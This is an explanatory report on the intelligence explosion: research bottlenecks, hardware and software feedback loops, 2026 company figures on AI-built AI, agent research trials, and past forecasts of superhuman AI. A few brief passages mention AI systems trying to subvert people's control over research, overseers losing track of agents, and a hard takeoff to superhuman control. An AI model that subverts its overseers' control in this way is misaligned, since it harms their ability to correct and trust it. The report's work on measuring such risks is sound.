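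These forecasts also cover the whole economy, including physical work. AI research is mostly done on computers, so its weak links may be automated much sooner. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes judging each field separately by the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Chan and colleagues say no empirical data show which AI research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

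Weak links are mainly a reason to expect delay. Charles Jones himself thinks AI could well accelerate economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Until then, the tasks that humans still do limit the pace, and that limit rises as the human share of tasks shrinks. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating if that share shrinks fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

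### Steps that take time

Some work would take time even if machines did all of it. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant example, since a large one can last three months or more. During a run, a model learns from one batch of data after another, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so a company can't make them all at once by adding researchers.

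If every new model needed three months of training from scratch, there could be only about four generations a year. If software improved at ten times today's pace, it would become about a hundred times as efficient during one of these runs, so the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. But if that hundredfold gain shortened training in proportion, a company could then produce an equally good model in less than a day. It would have to divide each gain between faster training and better models, which would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

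A company can also keep improving a trained model by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or changing how it uses them, all of which take much less time than a new training run. Chan and colleagues don't know how much these methods can improve a model. If the gains run out early and large models still need long training runs, the time between generations will limit the speed of an explosion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues more generally that adding researchers can speed up progress only so much. Standard models account for researchers duplicating one another's work, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Its productivity would not double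 in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined its staff, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model. This means everything that helps researchers to divide up their work, do it at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at once. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for using them together. Trammell considers three possibilities after full automation:

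- If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result is unchanged.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But the copies are very similar, which makes them less valuable as a group. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects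 companies to make their systems more varied.

He thinks a lack of researchers has usually limited past progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. Full automation could make coordination the greater limit. Chan and colleagues calculate that it could expand the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, which gave people time to learn how to organise larger groups.

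Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. He thinks the limits could delay or slow a technological explosion but probably won't prevent one. Even his third possibility could include an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense if the initial rise in speed were large enough.

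### Loops through chips and factories

If experiments need more chips, AI might help supply them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The software loop alone might cause an explosion. Software and chip design together could cause what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, and all three could cause a full-stack explosion.

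| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

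Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because diminishing returns affect it least. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots, and more than twice as many if they also improve their own design at all. Scarce materials could weaken this loop, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

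Hardware loops are slower because a better chip design does not improve chips that already exist. Factories have to make new chips, which then replace or add to the old stock. Engineers also have to test hardware in the physical world. Forethought also expects chip design to be harder to automate than software, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI. Chip production would probably be automated last, since it requires advanced robots and many kinds of physical work.

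Several feedback loops that are each too weak to produce an explosion alone can produce one together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress or automation in one field makes the others more productive. As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of research effort leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. If only one of the two improves, each doubling of effort leads to less than one further doubling, and progress slows down. But AI research effort depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so if both improve, each doubling of effort leads to 1.3 further doublings, and progress accelerates.

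Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues also expect a richer economy to spend more on compute and data, which could relieve two of the bottlenecks. Davidson and his colleagues use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential growth. Their result does not shorten the delays, so a factory that takes years to build still takes years at first. If a shortage of experimental compute stopped a software-driven explosion, hardware loops could therefore bring about a later and slower one.

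Physical limits would eventually cap any of these explosions. Forethought's figure for the software limit is especially uncertain. Forethought estimates that the first AI to match top human experts might take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn, and guesses that software could then become another ten million times as efficient. It considers two scenarios plausible. In one, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops drive later progress. In the other, there is no such burst, and AI at first improves about as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024. Progress then gradually accelerates as machines take over the chip industry, until AI capabilities double within months or less.

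## How strong the feedback is now

AI already helps people make better AI, so the loop that Good imagined is running in some form. Its strength depends on how much this help speeds up research, which is harder to measure than how much work AI does. Most of the evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves in 2026. Both companies sell the AI they report on and choose what to publish, though both also explain why their figures may be misleading.

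### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines of merged code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

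In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March, the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

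Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) objected to the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

In September Anthropic published a measure that is closer to research, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that 26% of its AI research and development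 was at AL4 in August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, give a starting share of under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. Both can be right if the share was just reaching 1% in March. Either way, the rise took about half a year.

The 26% figure doesn't show how much faster research is going. If that share of the work took up 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster but did not yet believe that it had doubled the speed.

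This is compatible with the survey because, by Amdahl's law, people who do half of their work four times as fast and the other half at the old speed finish all of it only 1.6 times as fast. Human review is already such a limit at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

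When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering on harder tasks.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on an approach that its supervisor then throws away. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at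 the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

OpenAI also found that each person running experiments ran more of them in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025. Its compute supply also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

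### Why METR ran out of tasks

People outside the companies can test finished models. To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the time at which that curve crosses 50%.

According to Anthropic's summary of results for its own models, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours two years later. The length of task the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and said this was near the most it could measure without new tasks.

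To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, too few remain that it usually fails, and a horizon of 20 hours is hard to distinguish from one of 60. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to work through them first. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore more reliable than any figure for the stronger models that followed, and the horizon can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

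A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, noted in March that the best model's horizon at 80% reliability was only an hour and ten minutes. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80%, so the choice of standard affects how long the tasks are much more than how fast they are getting longer.

### Execution and judgement

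AI systems do best at research when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was and don't carry over to real training.

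In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

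Anthropic has also tried to test models' judgement. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was good, the judging model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

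Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a harder test. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for running experiments.

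The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People only fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and choice of methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

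The agents could also consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted their drafts. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. They can't be sure, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about these two papers too.

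Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the team repeated one of the projects with it, so the result was not specific to Claude. Stronger models have come out since, but Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

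Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research of this kind. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents could speed up AI progress a great deal without being able to write a publishable paper. Someone who believes progress depends on choosing the right questions should expect agents to contribute much less.

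### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration before full automation:

return to research × capability response × research response > 1

The condition is met when the product of the return to research (*r*), the response of capabilities to efficiency, and the response of research effort to capabilities is at least 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the return is 1 and the capability response is 6.5, the research response must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity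 by 15%.

The return of 1 is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year. The assumption about effort is the weaker of the two, because they had no figures for what companies spend on running AI agents for research. They note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If such agents now make up a substantial part of research effort, effort is growing faster than they assumed and the return is lower. Efficiency may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the return. Their estimate covers only the main stage of training, and two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

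The capability response of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This is doubtful, since many past improvements in algorithms were useful only because companies were also using more compute.

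They have almost no direct evidence for the research response, so they roughly estimate it from the Anthropic survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. It would have had to rise about twelvefold to meet the condition.

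They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure also describes people's own output, and people are only one of the inputs to research. The staff were asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If productivity had only doubled over the 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The table keeps the capability response at 6.5 and varies the two growth rates used to calculate the return to research.

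| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.14 | 9 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 3.2 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.68 | 37 times |

If efficiency is growing at the highest published estimate, the fourfold gain in the survey would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This calculation combines figures from different studies that may not be compatible, so it is not good evidence that such acceleration has begun. But it shows that the conclusion depends on numbers nobody outside the companies knows well.

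Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research response from spending. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the importance of AI labour, which for a company that spends efficiently equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI. If that share is 10%, a one-point gain adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For a one-point gain to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half. The companies have not published this share.

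The research response is probably rising. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and early gains in capability may have helped much less than recent ones. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the latest models would already be above the threshold, which over eight points is a 3.4-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but could become so in the near future.

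AI can also speed up progress considerably while the product is below 1. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. Every 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56%, which leads to another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If companies kept adding staff and chips at the old rate, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. Its growth would not keep accelerating, though, and would slow down if the companies stopped expanding. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for similarly leaving out how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

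### What a narrow acceleration would look like

The calculation treats capability as a single number, but the feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms, not on the broad ones that matter to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress would be fastest where a computer can easily check results, as in software, games and mathematics. Machines might solve famous mathematical problems and suggest new materials through simulated chemistry, while fields that depend on messier evidence hardly changed. Scores on AI research benchmarks would rise much faster than economic output.

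Present conditions look somewhat like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But firms may be slow to adopt systems that could already help them, so the survey doesn't show that AI's abilities are narrow.

A narrow acceleration could also stall within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and improving the same process further achieves almost nothing. Progress would speed up briefly and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. It is easier to check that code runs faster than that a model design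 is better, so AI may well improve code long before it improves model designs.

Narrow progress could still lead to broader improvements. An AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples while in use. Such a method would help with many kinds of work outside AI research.

### Data that would settle the matter

Companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments, data and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators, several of which would help supply these numbers. The table combines the two sets of proposals.

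| Unknown | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | The compute needed each year to reach a fixed score | Companies have published little about the compute used to train models since 2024 |
| Growth of research effort | Number of researchers, and spending on staff and compute | Staff totals include people who do no research |
| Effect of better AI on research | Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Trials are expensive and leave out much of real research |
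| How far AI labour can replace experiments | Teams that receive random amounts of labour and compute | Large experiments are costly; asking managers is cheaper but less reliable |
| How people's work is changing | Software that records how researchers spend their time | Privacy |

No single indicator would be enough to show that AI is automating research. A company might spend a growing share of its budget on compute because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is training larger models. Automation would be the more likely explanation if researchers were also spending less time on experiments while efficiency grew faster.

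Other indicators concern people's control over the research. They include how often AI systems try to subvert it, how many defects reviewers miss in AI-generated work, which actions AI may take without approval, and how much AI contributes to important decisions. Companies could track some of these easily but might share the more sensitive ones only with auditors or governments.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* does not specify how much automation would be too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies this problem in all such indicators, and objects that none of the proposals makes further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. The 15% threshold can't fill that gap, because it marks the point where progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration, and people could lose track of what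 their agents were doing long before that.

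## Predictions of when it would happen

Writers have predicted dates for superhuman machines since the 1960s. Several of those dates have passed, which has made many researchers wary of the whole subject. But a date can refer to a machine that matches people, one that surpasses them, or the intelligence explosion that follows, and a forecaster can be wrong about one and right about another.

### The record so far

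| Prediction | Wording | What the date is for | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1962) | A guess of 1978 | A machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton and better" | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century" | An ultraintelligent machine, leading to an explosion | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993, abstract | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | The means to create it | Passed in 2023; arguable |
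| Vinge, 1993, main text | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence | Right about 2005; otherwise open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A target of 2010, preferably 2005 | A seed AI that becomes superhuman | Missed |
| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | A machine that can pass for a person in conversation | Open |
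| Kurzweil, 2005 | Around 2045 | The Singularity | Open |

Good did not date the machine and the explosion separately, because he expected one to lead to the other. He thought his prediction only somewhat more likely than not to come true, so its failure does not show that his judgement was bad. But his guess of 1978 also failed, and in 1970 he expected the machine in the early 1990s.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A prediction of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge gave a range of years ending in 2030. In a note from 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still found the range reasonable. Even in 2031 it may be hard to say whether he was right, because he never specified a test for greater-than-human intelligence. AI systems are already better than most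 people at many kinds of mathematics and programming, yet the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not produce an acceptable research paper.

Vinge's range also covers only the arrival of superhuman AI, which is the start of the process. In 1993 he expected the human era to end "shortly after" that. In the later version of the essay, he distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. If superhuman AI arrived in 2029 and a soft takeoff followed, his date would be right, but there might never be an intelligence explosion.

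Yudkowsky's dates were deadlines, so missing them was not a failed forecast in the usual sense. But they show that he thought a small project might produce an intelligence explosion in about a decade. He later disowned the dates along with the rest of his early writing.

Kurzweil repeated both dates, 2029 and 2045, in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala single out the 2029 wording above as clear enough to check. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer will pass for human before 2030, though a win for Kurzweil would not show that he is right about 2045.

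### From chips to dates

Most of these dates came from comparing computers with brains. Forecasters estimated how much computation a brain performs, extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level, and expected human-level AI at about that time. Vinge wrote that he based his range largely on the hardware trend. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil expected the power of all computers to exceed that of human brains within a few decades, and superhuman AI to appear around the same time.

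The least certain number in the calculation was the estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge described a workshop on thinking machines that the Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A few participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain, while others thought the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years, in 2012, and the second in about 66 years, in 2058. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in 10 to 40 years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range.

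Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would only have predicted when the hardware would be ready. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought people might not get it right until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. In the later version he called this the strongest argument against the Singularity. He half-jokingly proposed a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, hardware that doubled in power every two years would improve software by the same fixed amount every two years, so the improvement would not accelerate.

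Armstrong and Sotala make a similar criticism of what they call the "Moore's law hence AI" argument. They distinguish grind, which is progress through steady work and money, from insight, which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict. Nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, even though that problem is clearly stated. The hardware argument works only if AI requires nothing but grind, and forecasters often gave no argument that this was true.

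Forecasters who based their dates on hardware were right that computing power would matter a great deal. Even the sceptic Toby Walsh wrote in 2016 that recent advances had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, both of which needed more processing power. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware contributes only about a sixth of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and that higher spending and better algorithms contribute the rest. A forecast based on hardware prices alone would have missed most of that growth, so if its date turns out to be about right, that will be partly luck.

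### Ninety-five forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the author gave a 50% chance. If a prediction gave a date only for weaker or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, so the dates refer to somewhat different events.

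The 95 predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that current predictions looked just like failed ones. They had expected poor results, because experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI hardly ever get that feedback.

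They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others appeared in both of the groups being compared. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions made since 2000 by the kind of person who made them.

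| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differed, although each was small. People who had chosen to work on general AI were about as optimistic as futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. The tendency to predict dates a couple of decades away appears in every group except the last.

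Such a collection is also skewed toward people who expect AI soon, because they have more reason to publish a date. In a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, most computer scientists correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes most of the long-range ones. Forecasts of "15 to 25 years" made between 2005 and 2012 point to dates between 2020 and 2037, so it is too early to count most of them as further failures.

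There is still good reason to distrust precise dates that rest on someone's impression. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known AI predictions, including Kurzweil's. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

### Allen, Walsh and Brooks

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's 2045 date. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building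 something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow down instead because of a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to understand it.

Allen and Greaves thought that even advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. That claim now looks wrong, because engineers built language models that write software and prove theorems while neuroscientists were still far from explaining how people do either. The complexity brake is a form of diminishing returns and may well apply to AI research, but it is not enough to determine the date. Their conclusion about 2045 may still prove correct.

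Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years (2046 to 2056), although his paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is often read as predicting that it is far away. He doubted that there would be a runaway, which he defined as exponential growth in machine intelligence that quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Three of his six arguments against it, on the limits of mere speed, diminishing returns and possible ceilings on intelligence, resemble objections that Vinge, Thorstad and others have made.

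Walsh's argument from "meta-intelligence" is more distinctive. He wrote that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how one learns tasks. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning. Likewise, a neural network that recognised speech more accurately had not improved deep learning, and every improvement to the algorithms had been "hard won" by human intelligence. That was true in 2016, but AI systems now write much of the software used to develop their successors, so Walsh could no longer write that only people improve the algorithms. His distinction still has some force, because agents are much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

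Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and whether that meant the intelligence of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. This is a fair objection to Good's wording, but it does not apply to definitions that depend only on the ability to do AI research. He accepted that there could be a tipping point at some level. His last argument was that even exponential improvement cannot solve undecidable problems or keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. This is correct, but AI research could speed up enormously without solving any of these problems.

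In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh and had also considered the evidence on the other side. On balance, he leaned towards expecting the Singularity, though he thought it might not happen. He and Walsh disagreed more about how large the obstacles are than about which ones exist.

*The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 MIT Technology Review essay by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, warns against "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that a steep curve will continue. Exponential growth can end for lack of demand as well as at a physical limit. The storage on a $400 iPod rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and Brooks used to extend that curve when raising money for his laboratory. The curve implied 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone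 that year had 256. An iPod could already hold any reasonable person's music by 2007, so nobody needed more storage.

Some of his examples have dated quickly. He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's general-purpose models answer such questions easily. He also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", but years of fairly regular improvement have followed. His warning that deployment is slow has held up better. Cars stay on the road for decades, and he found factories still running on a control system introduced in 1968. This slow turnover is a strong reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but it has less bearing on a software-driven explosion inside an AI company.

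On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. He was right about both but did not foresee that it would be language models. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at the same speed.

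### Dates people give now

Recent forecasts come from several sources. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026. The institute surveyed a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website, combines forecasts from its users, and the dates below are from its July 2026 question list. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, which describes tentative extrapolations of AI's ability to do research.

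| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation reported by *Exame* | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several written tests and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
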